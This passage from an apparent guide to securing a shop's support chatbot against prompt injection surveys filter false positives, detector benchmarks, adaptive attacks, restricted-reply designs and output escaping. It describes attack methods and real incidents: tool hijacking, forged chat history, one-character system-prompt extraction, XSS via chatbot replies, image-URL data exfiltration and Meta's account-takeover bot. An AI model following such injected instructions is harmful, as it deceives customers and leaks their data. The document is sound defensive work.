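The study acknowledges that it didn't test an attacker who knows the filters and writes around them. It makes a reasonable case for filtering at more than one point, since each added layer lowered the attack success rate. But the rate for a real support assistant would probably be higher than 11.3%, and that figure is of little use for judging the risk of false statements about returns.

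### When attacks are rare

More than half of the messages in this test were attacks. Nearly all messages on a shop's website are ordinary questions, so even a filter with a low false positive rate will flag many more ordinary questions than attacks.

Suppose an assistant receives 100,000 messages, of which 100 are attacks, and its filters perform as Ahmed and colleagues report. About 89 of the attacks fail, and the filters block or alter 4,795 of the 99,900 harmless messages. The share of alarms that are real attacks is

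p × c / (p × c + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of messages that are attacks, c the share of attacks caught and f the false positive rate. Here it comes to 1.8%, so a person checking the alarms would read about 54 harmless messages for every attack. With a false positive rate of 7.4%, there would be about 7,400 false alarms.

Even the 89 overstates the filters' effect, because the study's detection rate is the share of attacks that didn't succeed. That rate is 28.6% for the assistant with no filters, so about 29 of the 100 attacks would have failed anyway.

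At the same rates, the kitchenware shop, which gets 2,000 questions a month, would block or alter the messages of about 96 customers to deal with two attacks. If the attacks only tried to make the assistant write a poem, the filter would do more harm than the attackers. For half of its alarms to be correct, the filter would need a false positive rate below 0.09%, or about one harmless message in 1,100.

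The 2025 paper *PromptShield* tests its detector at many thresholds, measuring the share of attacks caught and the share of harmless messages blocked (the false positive rate) at each. It then chooses a threshold with a low enough false positive rate, whereas the more usual method treats a missed attack and a false alarm as equally bad. A shop could also use the false positive rate to set its threshold, measuring it on its own old chats, as long as someone checks that they are harmless.

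The shop can also reduce the harm from false alarms. The assistant could respond to a suspicious question with a link to the returns page instead of a refusal, which would help an innocent customer without giving an attacker anything.

### Which harmless messages get blocked

Filters tend to raise false alarms on text that resembles an attack. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) tested a similar set of layers and found that they interfered with 5.7% of harmless retrievals. Most of these contained instruction-like language, such as technical documentation describing system commands. A passage scanner could likewise remove the kettle return instructions from a shop's help page.

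Customers' messages can have the same problem. "Ignore my last message, I found the receipt" is a natural thing to type into a returns chat. For *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) collected harmless prompts about security-related subjects from public sources. A detector with an F1 score above 0.98 on ordinary test data wrongly flagged about a third of them, a weakness the high score did not reveal. Shire and Kim chose the prompts to be difficult, so a shop should see far fewer false alarms.

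For the three detectors they trained, Shire and Kim found no threshold that gave both an F1 score of at least 0.95 and a false positive rate of at most 10% on the public prompts. Training on additional harmless examples that looked like attacks nearly eliminated false alarms on the test prompts they had curated, but many remained on the public ones. A shop that uses its own list of such examples to improve its filter may therefore prevent false alarms on those messages but few others.

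### Detectors on unfamiliar text

In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) compared fifteen detectors on text from three sources. The first, τ-bench, simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline. Liu ran the database lookups needed for its tasks, which gave 1,533 results known to be harmless, then added attack instructions to product names, as a dishonest marketplace seller might. The others were AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks, and BIPIA, a collection of emails, tables and programming answers with planted instructions.

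The first column of figures in the table uses each detector's default threshold. For the other columns, Liu adjusted the threshold to allow 1% false positives on the same data.

| Detector | False positives on τ-bench | Caught on τ-bench | Caught on AgentDojo | Caught on BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 11.0% | 52.7% | 2.1% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 66.9% | 10.1% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Prismor | 46.2% | 15.2% | 72.2% | 4.0% |
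| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.0% | 57.9% | 69.4% | 10.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.7% | 100.0% | 82.2% | 37.7% |

PIGuard had the best BIPIA score of the detectors, but it caught almost none of the attacks on AgentDojo. It also gave the highest possible attack score to a banking tool's message that read only "Password updated." Prompt Guard 2 scored lower on BIPIA, but it would be a better choice for the simulated shop because it never raised a false alarm there.

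False positive rates were fairly similar on τ-bench and AgentDojo, but rates on ordinary text differed from those on database results. ProtectAI v2 flagged only 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails. A returns assistant retrieves ordinary web text, so a filter's false positive rate there might be closer to these figures than to the ones in the table.

Training data explains much of the pattern. PIGuard was trained on 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. Its training data also included most of the attack instructions used in the τ-bench test, but as short standalone prompts. When these instructions appeared inside product records, PIGuard caught them no more often than instructions that were not in its training data. Liu concludes that a detector works on inputs whose form resembles its training data. Ahmed and colleagues trained their question filter on attacks from BIPIA and a second public collection,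 and drew their test set from the same two collections.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) compared two ways of testing detectors trained on 18 datasets. The usual test uses new examples from the same datasets, while the other uses a dataset left out of training entirely. The usual test gave an AUC, the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless text, that was 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points higher. Anyone evaluating a filter should therefore keep at least one source of attacks out of its training data, and keep all versions of an attack on the same side of the split between training and test data, as Shire and Kim did.

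### Attackers who adapt

The PIArena tests by Geng and colleagues, which the previous section used to compare models, also covered filters. The table gives averages over 13 sets of tasks with a small open model. Without an attack, the task score is 0.74 with no filter, and a drop below that shows how much a filter interferes with normal use. The adaptive attack rewrites the planted text in response to feedback.

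| Filter | What it does | Task score without an attack | Simple request succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 0.74 | 56% | 99% |
| PISanitizer | Removes suspicious text | 0.74 | 11% | 86% |
| PromptArmor | Removes suspicious text | 0.74 | 50% | 92% |
| PIGuard | Blocks the request | 0.72 | 27% | 79% |
| PromptGuard | Blocks the request | 0.66 | 30% | 92% |
| DataSentinel | Blocks the request | 0.55 | 26% | 45% |
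| Attention Tracker | Blocks the request | 0.15 | 0% | 1% |

The only filter that stopped the adaptive attack made the assistant nearly useless. PISanitizer did very well in the test with simple requests but failed in 86% of cases when the attacker adapted.

Averages also hide large differences between tasks. With no attack, PromptGuard reduced accuracy on questions about retrieved web passages from 97% to 51%, while PIGuard reduced it only to 95%. PIGuard made no difference when the planted documents contained false facts but no instructions.

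The adaptive attack in PIArena depends on knowing why an attempt failed. The attacking program makes the injected text less conspicuous if the filter detected it, and more forceful if the model ignored it. A chatbot that shows a special warning when its filter blocks something gives the attacker this information. Using the same neutral reply for every unanswered question gives away less, though a patient attacker can still learn from whether an attempt worked.

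*The Attacker Moves Second* found that attackers who adapt can defeat most published defenses, though defenders can argue that some filters still make attacks much harder. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) built a "sanitizer", a language model that receives the user's request and a tool's output and rewrites the output to remove any suspected injection. A chatbot could use a sanitizer on its retrieved passages, but this would require extra model calls.

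With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the sanitizer reduced the attack success rate from 58% to zero. The researchers then tried harder attacks on AgentDojo's workplace-chat tasks. They disguised instructions as trusted metadata and, if that failed, had another model, which was told about the defense, revise the attack up to ten times. The success rate rose to 30% against the sanitizer and 75.5% against PromptArmor. A 30% success rate is too high for an assistant that must never send customers to a fraudulent website, but the sanitizer was harder to defeat than PromptArmor.

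Its effect on normal use was mixed. Without attacks, the share of completed tasks fell from 83% to 74% on AgentDojo but rose from 52% to 59% on τ-bench. An off-the-shelf detector stopped every attack on τ-bench, but the agent then completed only 7% of its tasks.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues also found errors in the tests. Some AgentDojo attacks overwrote information that the agent needed, such as the amount on a bill, so it failed the task even when it ignored the attack. Another test suite, Agent Security Bench, forced the attacker's tools into the set that the agent was using. Removing this forced inclusion cut the attack success rate against an undefended agent from about 74% to 9%. A test of the returns assistant should therefore include the hostile review alongside the real policy passage. Otherwise, the model may answer wrongly only because it never received the policy.

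### Reading the model's internal state

Other detectors examine the model's internal calculations instead of the text. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, looked at the numbers inside a model after it has processed a tool's result and before it writes anything. They trained a probe to turn these numbers into a score:

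probability of an injection = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of internal numbers, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. On tasks, attacks and instructions all absent from training, the best probe for each of eight open models had an AUC between 0.934 and 0.979.

A model can therefore follow an injection even when it contains a clear sign of one. Dong and colleagues used the probe to trigger a defense. When the probe's score exceeds 0.5, the software starts the model's reasoning with a short warning about injected instructions. On difficult AgentDojo tasks, this reduced the attack success rate of Qwen3.5-27B from 34.6% to zero, while the share of harmless tasks it completed fell from 92.4% to 89.7%. Adding the warning to every turn stopped the attacks equally well but reduced the share of harmless tasks completed to 82.4%.

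The probes also detected attacks that another model had repeatedly rewritten, with an AUC of at least 0.99 on both models tested. In another test, the researchers added a sentence telling the model not to encode its awareness of the injection, and the AUC was still at least 0.956. However, the rewriting program in the first test kept versions that fooled the agent rather than the probe. An attacker who could see the probe's scores and write text to lower them might do better.

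AUC also doesn't show how many false alarms a probe would raise on a public website. Injections made up about a fifth to a quarter of the cases in the held-out data for one of the larger models, compared with one in a thousand in the example above.

A shop that rents a commercial model can't see its internal state. But Dong and colleagues passed other models' conversations through the small open model Qwen3-8B, and a probe reading Qwen3-8B's internal state detected injections about as well as each model's own probe did. A plugin maker could run a similar model just to check retrieved passages. No one has tested this on an FAQ chatbot, where the planted text may only ask for a different answer rather than an action.

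### How many attempts a test needs

Suppose the shop tries ten attacks on its assistant and all of them fail. If the true success rate is r, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − r)^n. The highest rate that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time is

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Attempts, all unsuccessful | Highest plausible success rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
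| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Ten attacks in a row can fail even if the assistant obeys one in four on average. In the water-bottle experiment by Kaya and colleagues, seven models never followed the planted comment in 30 runs each under the tool role, but the true rate for any one of them could still be almost 10%. To claim a rate below 1%, the shop needs about 300 attempts with no successes, or about 470 with one.

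The same calculation applies to false alarms. Even if Ahmed and colleagues had seen none on their 224 harmless questions, the true rate could have been as high as 1.3%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless messages without a false alarm. The kitchenware shop receives that many in six weeks, so checking the messages is harder than collecting them.

These bounds assume that the attempts are independent. Sending one attack 300 times shows how consistently the assistant handles that attack, and 300 close paraphrases show only a little more. The attempts should vary in wording, goal and position. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) uses separate datasets for direct attacks, instructions hidden in documents, role-play prompts, and harmless messages containing words typical of attacks, because each tests for a different weakness. For the returns assistant, the shop should also test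 planted links and false statements about its policy, and have a person compare the replies with the real policy.

A bound of 1% also applies only to the kinds of attack in the test. The shop can learn more by having a colleague spend a few hours attacking the assistant, revising each attempt after seeing the reply. It should report those results separately, because a person who keeps trying until something works isn't producing a random sample. The shop can save the successful attacks and rerun them whenever it changes the model, the system prompt or a filter. If it adjusts a filter to stop those attacks, it needs new ones to measure the improvement.

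## Restricting the assistant to predefined actions and approved answers

The shop can rule out its assistant sending a customer to a fraudulent website by having the model pick from a list of approved replies instead of writing its own. Ordinary code then displays the shop's text for the chosen reply and discards everything else the model produces. Testing alone can't guarantee this protection, no matter how many test attacks fail.

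### How the code checks the model's choice

Staff first write the replies and give each one a short label. The returns assistant might have one reply for opened goods, one for faulty goods and one for delivery times, plus a reply labeled "none" for questions that nothing on the list answers. For each question, the software runs a few lines of code:

```
choice = model(labels and descriptions, history, question)
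if choice is not exactly one of the labels:
    choice = "none"
show the stored reply for choice
```

The reply for "none" could say that the assistant can't help with the question and link to the contact form. The same reply is the default for invalid output, so if the model starts writing a poem, the customer sees this reply instead. An error message that repeats the invalid output would defeat this safeguard by showing the attacker's text in the chat window.

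The comparison has to be exact, because a program that only searches the output for a label would accept "opened-goods" even in a sentence explaining why that reply doesn't fit.

Many model providers can also force the output into a given format by blocking any token that would break it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) recommends this, with a loop that checks the output and tries again as a fallback. The model then has to return a valid label even when no reply fits, so "none" must be one of the options. The shop should still keep the check in its own code and log the outputs that fail it. David C of the NCSC points out that attackers usually have to refine their attacks, so failed calls can reveal an attempt early.

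### Action selection and context minimization

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns that make an application resist prompt injection even if the model doesn't. Their general rule is that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. Two of the six patterns suit an FAQ chatbot.

In the action-selector pattern, the model translates a request into one of several predefined actions and never receives the results. The paper compares it to a "switch" statement, which runs one of several branches of code depending on a value. A customer-service chatbot could, for example, fetch a link to the customer's last order, or refer the customer to the password settings page or the payment settings page.

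The context-minimization pattern deletes the visitor's message from the context once the software no longer needs it. Suppose a visitor asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds an instruction to give a large discount. The model first turns the request into a database query. The software then deletes the message, and the model writes its reply from the query's results alone. The returns assistant could use this pattern to make its approved replies friendlier. A second call to the model would rewrite the stored text without seeing the visitor's question, but it could drop an exception from the returns policy even without an attack.

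The paper applies both patterns to a furniture retailer's chatbot. It assumes that the knowledge base leaves out product reviews, so the main threat is the visitor's own message. The visitor might attempt a "screenshot attack", getting the chatbot to say something embarrassing and publishing the result.

The retailer could put a classifier in front of the model to reject questions that aren't about furniture. A visitor can get around it by asking about a sofa and adding an unrelated request, because the classifier makes one decision for the whole message. A stricter alternative is for the software to use cosine similarity to compare the message with a list of permitted requests, then run the one that matches. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept that an attacker can manipulate the similarity score, but they expect every request on the list to be safe to run.

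That argument works only if the software runs the stored request. If it only checks the visitor's message against the list and then passes on the original wording, other instructions can reach the model inside a message that resembles a permitted request.

### What a fixed list guarantees

Information theory gives a limit on how much an attacker can influence a reply. Let A be the attacker's text and R the reply, which is one of K fixed texts. The information that R carries about A, measured in bits, satisfies

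I(A; R) ≤ H(R) ≤ log₂ K

where H(R) is the uncertainty about which reply will appear. It is highest when all K replies are equally likely. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) uses the same reasoning for a manipulated model whose output has to pass through a strict format check, where the limit is the logarithm of the number of outputs that can get through. K therefore includes the default reply and any error messages.

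A chatbot that picks one of 64 approved replies can convey at most 6 bits per turn. If it can choose up to three different replies and their order, there are 254,080 possible outputs and the limit rises to about 18 bits. A freely written reply of 200 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 could in principle carry about 3,300 bits, enough for a web address and a persuasive story.

The limit still holds if a second model call rewrites the chosen reply, as long as that call sees only the approved text. The attacker can then influence the final wording only through the choice of label. However, the shop can no longer guarantee that every word on the screen is its own.

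The limit applies to each turn, so secrets in the system prompt still aren't safe. An attacker could tell the model to choose its replies according to the characters in the system prompt. At 6 bits a turn, each reply could reveal one character from a 64-character alphabet. Extracting a 1,000-character prompt would take 1,000 messages, or about a day and a half at 30 messages an hour, if the model followed the instruction perfectly.

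A count of bits doesn't measure harm. One bit is enough to wrongly tell a customer that she can't return a kettle. The worst outcome is that the model chooses the wrong approved reply, and the harm then depends on how staff wrote the replies. "No, we can't take this item back" can mislead a customer if the model chooses it by mistake. "We can't take back opened water filters. You can return other opened goods within 30 days" gives her the correct rule even then. Replies that start with a bare "Yes" also allow screenshot attacks, in which a visitor asks an outrageous question and steers the model to that reply.

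### The hostile review in four designs

The kettle review can do its full damage in only one of the four designs.

| Design | Does the review reach the program? | Worst result of the review | Worst result of a visitor's own message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | No | None | The wrong stored reply |
| Classifier | Only if it gets into the training examples | The wrong stored reply | The wrong stored reply |
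| Language model picks a reply | Only if the software adds scraped passages | The wrong approved reply | The wrong approved reply |
| Language model writes the reply | Yes, when the search retrieves it | A false refusal and the reviewer's link | Almost any text |

With keyword rules, the customer who asks about returning her opened kettle gets the returns policy, but she might get no answer if she asks whether she can send it back. The classifier would probably handle either wording, although it could confuse opened goods with unopened ones. The review can't affect the answer unless someone adds scraped text to the training examples.

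A language model that picks from a list needs only the labels, their descriptions and the conversation. The software doesn't have to search the product pages, and if it doesn't, the hostile review has no effect. If developers add retrieved passages to help the model choose, the review could push the model toward a refusal meant for another product, but the reviewer's link still couldn't appear.

Where the model writes the reply, message roles and filters make the refusal and the link less likely without ruling them out.

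An assistant can also quote existing text instead of choosing an approved answer or writing its own. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss a chatbot for medication leaflets, where the law may forbid any statement that isn't in the leaflet. In their design, the model finds the relevant passages and the chatbot displays them word for word. A user can still manipulate the selection, for instance to leave out a warning. A shop could display passages from its policy pages in the same way, without writing a separate list of replies. It would have to limit the search to text written by staff, or the assistant might display the hostile review, including its link.

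### When the model fills in the details

The guarantee weakens once the model supplies part of an action as free text. For example, if the model writes the address and message for an "email transcript" action, that one predefined action can have a practically unlimited number of outcomes.

Heaton (2026), in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, describes how security researcher Inti De Ceukelaire spent a few weekends testing customer-service chatbots and earned more than $50,000 in rewards for reporting flaws to companies. Some chatbots offered to email the visitor a copy of the conversation without properly checking who was asking. De Ceukelaire exploited this feature by forging a sender address and typing a simple instruction. The chatbot then wrote what was in effect a phishing email and sent it to someone else from the company's own address.

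Kaya and colleagues measured a similar weakness, which they call tool hijacking. They gave their simulated water-bottle assistant a tool that posts to Slack, a workplace chat program, whenever a customer mentions certain topics. The model supplies a channel and a topic, and the tool posts a sentence saying the topic came up in a chat. The model's instructions specified one channel and two topics, the brand name and "Purchase". The attacker wanted the tool to post to the channel that the whole company reads, with a malicious web address in place of the topic.

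The researchers used the same 11 models, system prompts and message roles as in their other direct injection tests. The table gives the share of runs in which the model called the tool with the attacker's channel and address.

| System prompt | Forged system message (OpenAI models only) | Forged assistant message | Ordinary user message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 30% | 48% | 37% |
| Hardened | 40% | 67% | 38% |
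| Hardened, coding banned | 60% | 71% | 37% |

Hardening the system prompt had nearly eliminated the other attacks by visitors who could only send user messages, but it made no difference to this one. With forged messages, the attack succeeded more often against the hardened prompt. Posting notifications was part of the assistant's role, which may explain why a ban on unrelated tasks didn't help.

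The averages again obscure large differences between models. Claude 3.5 Haiku and the three Gemini models followed the ordinary user message in every run and account for 120 of the 124 successes in that column. The paper's text gives a success rate of 20–100% for user messages, depending on the provider, but its results show 0–2% for OpenAI's models.

Kaya and colleagues then had a language model rewrite the tool's instructions. The new instructions were for the assistant to ignore any request to call the tool or change its arguments, and to use only the configured channel and topics. Attack success rates fell by 40–75%. This is an easy improvement to make, but the plugins they studied didn't offer it. If the reduction were the same for attacks in ordinary user messages, about 9–22% of them would still succeed.

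Code can enforce the same rule completely if the developer hard-codes the channel and has the program reject any topic except the two configured ones. The attack in this experiment then can't succeed with any model, because the model can't post to the company-wide channel or include a web address. An attacker can still trigger false notifications about the two permitted topics, which wastes someone's time but doesn't expose staff to phishing.

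The code could email the transcript only to the address stored in a logged-in customer's account. Offering the transcript as a download instead would avoid sending email.

Few of these chatbots had tools in April 2025, two months after the most popular plugin introduced them. Kaya and colleagues found 144 chatbots with active tools, while the plugin was on about 7,600 websites. Of these chatbots, 43 could search the web and 40 used a scheduling service that only shows public calendar links. Another 42 had tools that the site's own developers had built, and metadata suggested that some of these could look up orders, recover passwords or write emails. The researchers didn't test them because testing could have changed something on a real site.

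### When an approved action does harm

A strict list of allowed actions offers no protection if one of them is dangerous. In March 2026, Meta introduced an AI support assistant for Facebook and Instagram that could reset passwords and change account details. In late May, attackers used it to take over well-known Instagram accounts, including those of the Obama White House and the cosmetics chain Sephora.

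According to The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot*, the attackers used a VPN to appear to be in the account owner's region, started a password reset, and asked the chatbot to change the email address on the account. The chatbot sent a confirmation code to the new address, then a password reset link. The code could verify only that the attackers had access to the new address. Sending a confirmation to the old address, or to a device the owner had already verified, would have stopped the attack.

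Meta disabled these functions on the evening of May 29. It said it had fixed an issue that let outsiders request password reset emails for some users, and that "there was no breach of our systems" (TechRadar, *Meta patches flaw that allowed MetaAI support bot to hand out password*). *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access to Other People’s Instagram* (Tangermann, 2026) cites a report by 404 Media, whose journalists saw Telegram messages suggesting that the flaw had existed for several months.

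The Decoder calls the attack a prompt injection, but it might be more accurate to say that the attackers exploited a missing identity check. They apparently didn't need to override any instructions, because they asked for something the assistant was meant to do. A model that perfectly resisted injection could have made the same mistake, and so could a web form without the check.

### When results return to the model

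The action-selector pattern also requires keeping the results of actions out of the model's context. Suppose the shop's assistant can look up an order, and the model reads the record before choosing its next action. The record might include a courier's delivery note or a stranger's gift message. Either could contain instructions, which would make the assistant vulnerable to indirect injection again, even though staff approved every action on the list.

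The simplest solution is for the code to put the order's status into a stored reply, such as "Your order is on its way", without showing the record to the model. If the model has to act on the result, the software can restrict the types of data the model receives. The design in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) passes only restricted types, such as whole numbers, to the model that chooses actions, as does the isolated reader that Wen and colleagues tested.

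*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) adds rules that depend on how much information each data type can carry. The software labels every piece of data as trusted or untrusted and records its type. Anything the model produces from a mix of trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted. Before each action, ordinary code checks the labels and stops the action if it would break the operator's policy. A policy might accept a yes or no from an untrusted document, since that limits the document's influence to 1 bit, but reject a sentence from the same document.

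Such a rule works better for order lookups than for questions about returns. A false "yes" about a package causes a short misunderstanding, while a yes-or-no answer about returns could repeat the reviewer's lie.

### Limiting what the assistant may do

David C advises developers to judge a system by what an attacker could do with direct access to its tools, since a manipulated model may use them however the attacker wants. He favors limiting the system's actions with ordinary code over trying to keep malicious text away from the model.

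*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, similarly recommends giving an assistant only the actions and data it strictly needs. It also recommends enforcing those limits outside the model, where nothing in the context can change them. The brief mentions a "logged out" mode, in which an assistant works without access to the user's credentials. Most FAQ questions can be answered in this mode.

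The brief repeats a warning against combining three abilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The returns assistant would have all three if it looked up orders, read reviews and emailed transcripts. Removing any one of them makes it much harder for an attacker to use a review to steal a customer's details.

If the shop wants to add a few actions to its list, it can decide in advance what the code supplies for each one and the worst an attacker could achieve with it.

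| Action | What the code supplies | Worst outcome of a wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| Show the returns policy | The stored text | An answer to the wrong question |
| Show an order's status | The order number, from the customer's login | The customer sees their own order without asking |
| Email a return label | The address on file, with a limit of one email per order per day | One unwanted email |
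| Hand over to staff | The customer's message | Wasted staff time |
| Change the account's email address | A link to the account page | The customer opens a page they don't need |

In every row, the model supplies only the label. The order lookup should also use a database account that can read orders but not change them. If a mistake in the program let an attacker send other commands to the database, they still couldn't cancel an order.

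Identity checks belong in the code for the same reason. An order number typed into the chat doesn't prove who is typing, even if the model accepts the explanation that comes with it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest asking customers for their credentials when the assistant is about to act on their behalf, or blocking access to other customers' data for the whole session. The assistant should never have more rights than the customer using it. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025), a framework for managing the risks of AI agents, includes tools that fail to verify a user's identity or permissions among its examples of security risks.

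Rate limits reduce the damage that the other controls fail to prevent. They slow down an attacker who extracts the system prompt one character at a time, and they keep a visitor from filling the staff's inbox with handovers. Since a visitor can get around a per-session limit by opening a new chat, the shop can also set an overall limit on emails and model calls.

Human handover lets customers get help when the list has no suitable answer. Staff should receive the customer's message as written, since a summary by the model would be free text that an attacker could influence. The original message can still contain hidden characters that a model reads but a person doesn't see, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note, so staff should clean it before pasting it into another AI tool.

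The Frontier Model Forum also recommends asking for human confirmation before irreversible actions, but warns that people may click through such requests without reading them. If a returns assistant asked customers to confirm every lookup, they would soon stop reading the requests. It should ask only before actions like canceling an order, and the code should generate the confirmation text so that it describes what will actually happen.

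### What the restrictions cost

An assistant with a fixed list can't answer a question that nobody anticipated. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that it will wrongly reject harmless requests that differ too much from the list, but they don't measure how often. Kaya and colleagues don't measure this either. Their experiments counted successful attacks, not how many customers got a useful answer. A shop therefore has to use its own customers' questions to measure how often the assistant wrongly rejects them.

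It needs three numbers. The first is coverage, c, the share of questions that some reply on the list answers. For those questions, a is the share for which the model picks the right reply. For the remaining questions, d is the share for which it correctly picks "none". If every mistake produces a wrong reply, then

share answered correctly = c × a

share answered wrongly = c × (1 − a) + (1 − c) × (1 − d)

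Suppose the kitchenware shop gets 2,000 questions a month and finds that c is 85%, a is 95% and d is 80%. These figures are invented. The assistant would answer 1,615 questions correctly and refer 240 to the contact form, but 145 customers would get a reply that doesn't fit. The hostile review in the earlier example, which also used invented numbers, misled six customers a month.

The restricted assistant is not necessarily worse. A customer who asks about a loose lid and gets the delivery times will notice the mistake and ask again, whereas one who gets a fluent but false refusal may believe it. An assistant that writes its own replies also makes mistakes without an attacker. But the shop should count ordinary errors before deciding that prompt injection is its biggest problem. Two members of staff could label 300 old questions in an afternoon or two, enough to estimate a to within about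 three percentage points.

Staff also have to maintain the list. If the shop extends its returns period, they have to find every reply that mentions 30 days. Placeholders for prices and deadlines help, provided the code fills them from the shop's records. If the model fills them, they become free text again. New products bring new questions, and a monthly review of the questions that returned "none" would show which replies are missing. As the list grows, its entries become more alike, and the model may become less reliable at choosing between them.

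Fixed replies also sound stiff. A customer who writes about a birthday present that arrived broken gets the same paragraph on faulty goods as everyone else. If she also asks how long a replacement takes, a chatbot limited to one reply can answer only half of her message. Allowing up to three replies lets it answer both questions and adds little risk, since staff still write every word.

A shop that finds this too limiting can restrict only the subjects where a wrong answer costs money. The assistant would give approved replies about refunds, deadlines and payment, while the model could write freely about other subjects, such as whether a kettle is noisy. A first call to the model picks the subject from the customer's messages alone, so the hostile review can't influence that choice. The review can still influence the answers the model writes freely, so an answer about a loose lid might bring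 up returns. The shop could remove passages that mention returns before the model writes those answers, but this filter would have the same weaknesses as other filters.

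## Links, markup and false statements in the displayed answer

An assistant that writes its own replies can do harm without any tools. A customer may believe a false statement in a reply or click on a link in it, and the browser may run code or load an image before the customer reads the reply.

### Replies that run as code

HTML, the language of web pages, uses tags in angle brackets to control what the browser does. If the chat program inserts the model's reply into the page unchanged, the browser treats any tags in it as part of the page. Some tags only make text bold, but others start scripts, which are small programs that run in the visitor's browser. Cross-site scripting (XSS) is an attack that inserts a script into someone else's page.

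Such a script has the same rights as the shop's own code on that page. It could record what the customer types, display a fake login form or, if she is logged in, place an order through her account. The assistant can't do any of this itself, but the script runs in her browser. The hostile reviewer doesn't need to get tags past the scraper, because he can ask for markup in ordinary words and the model can write it.

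Cybernews' *Lenovo “Lena” AI Chatbot Exploited via XSS Prompt Injection* (August 2025) describes a cross-site scripting (XSS) flaw in the support chatbot on Lenovo's website, which ran on GPT-4. The researchers exploited it with a single 400-character message. The message began with an ordinary question about a laptop, then asked for the answer in HTML with an image at the end. The image didn't exist, and when it failed to load, the browser ran a command in the markup that sent its session cookies, which identify a logged-in user, to a server the attacker controlled.

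Lenovo's server saved this reply in the conversation history. If the attacker then asked for a human, a support agent would open the chat, and the agent's browser would run the same command. Cybernews warned that an attacker with the agent's cookie could log in to the support system without a password and possibly read other customers' chats. The researchers thought the flaw might also let an attacker run commands on Lenovo's systems, but they didn't try any. Lenovo confirmed the XSS vulnerability and said it had "implemented corrective actions". It said the researchers' disclosure had let it fix the problem "without putting our customers at risk".

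Quarkslab, a security company, took over an administrator's account in a client's live system through a script in a chatbot's reply. It later reproduced the attack with a mock medical assistant. The chat window ran the script, which could read the session cookie. Each conversation had a predictable web address, and the server never checked who was requesting it, so an administrator only had to open a link to the attacker's conversation for the attack to work.

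In both cases, the script could reach a second person's browser. A script is much less dangerous if it runs only for the visitor who asked for it. Pen Test Partners, a security firm, found four flaws in the support chatbot of the train operator Eurostar, which has since fixed them. CX Today's *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* reports that one flaw let visitors run scripts in their own chat window. Another was a version of the forged-history problem. City AM's *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed* explains that the server properly checked only the latest message.

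The chatbot had no connection to sensitive customer data, but according to SiliconANGLE (2025), the firm warned that the flaws would matter more if Eurostar added bookings or accounts. The blogger mldangelo objects that the firm never showed a script running in another person's browser or any access to other people's data. That is a fair objection about how serious the flaws were at Eurostar, but a chatbot that reads customer reviews, shares a cache or passes chats to staff could deliver the same markup to other people.

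SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* (2026) covers a claim by Rein Security that attackers could combine flaws in a major retailer's assistant to bypass its security controls. This case, from July 2026, is harder to judge than Lenovo's because the claim is the security company's own, whereas Lenovo confirmed the flaw in its chatbot.

### Escaping the reply

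The shop can prevent most of these attacks by escaping the reply, which means replacing characters that have a special meaning in HTML with codes for displaying them:

```
The model writes:     <b>30 days</b>
The page contains:    &lt;b&gt;30 days&lt;/b&gt;
The customer sees:    <b>30 days</b>
```

Escaping makes the browser display angle brackets as text instead of treating them as a tag. This gives the browser a firm boundary between instructions and data, as a parameterized query does for a database. Language models lack such a boundary. Quarkslab considers validating and encoding every reply the most important fix for the attack it carried out. Searching replies for dangerous tags is less reliable, since a filter that only removed script tags would have missed Lenovo's image.

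The chat window can also display everything as plain text, without bold type, lists or clickable links. If the shop wants some formatting, its code can allow a few harmless tags and escape everything else. Every screen that shows replies needs the same protection, including the support agents' screen and the dashboard where the shop reads its logs.

### Images that carry text out

Many chat windows support Markdown, which uses symbols to produce bold text, links and images. Escaping HTML can leave these symbols unchanged, so a program that escapes the reply before formatting the Markdown may still display an attacker's image.

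To show an image, the browser requests it from the web address in the reply. The address can contain extra text, which the server can record. If an injection makes the model write an address on the attacker's server that includes words from its context window, the browser sends those words to the attacker as soon as it displays the reply. An address of 2,000 characters could carry about 300 words, and the customer might notice only a broken image.

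The best-documented case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an employee's work email and files. Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in early 2025. Microsoft fixed it in May and published it in June under the catalog number CVE-2025-32711. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe the attack from public reports:

1. The attacker sends an employee an email with instructions that read like a request to a colleague, which gets them past Microsoft's injection classifier.
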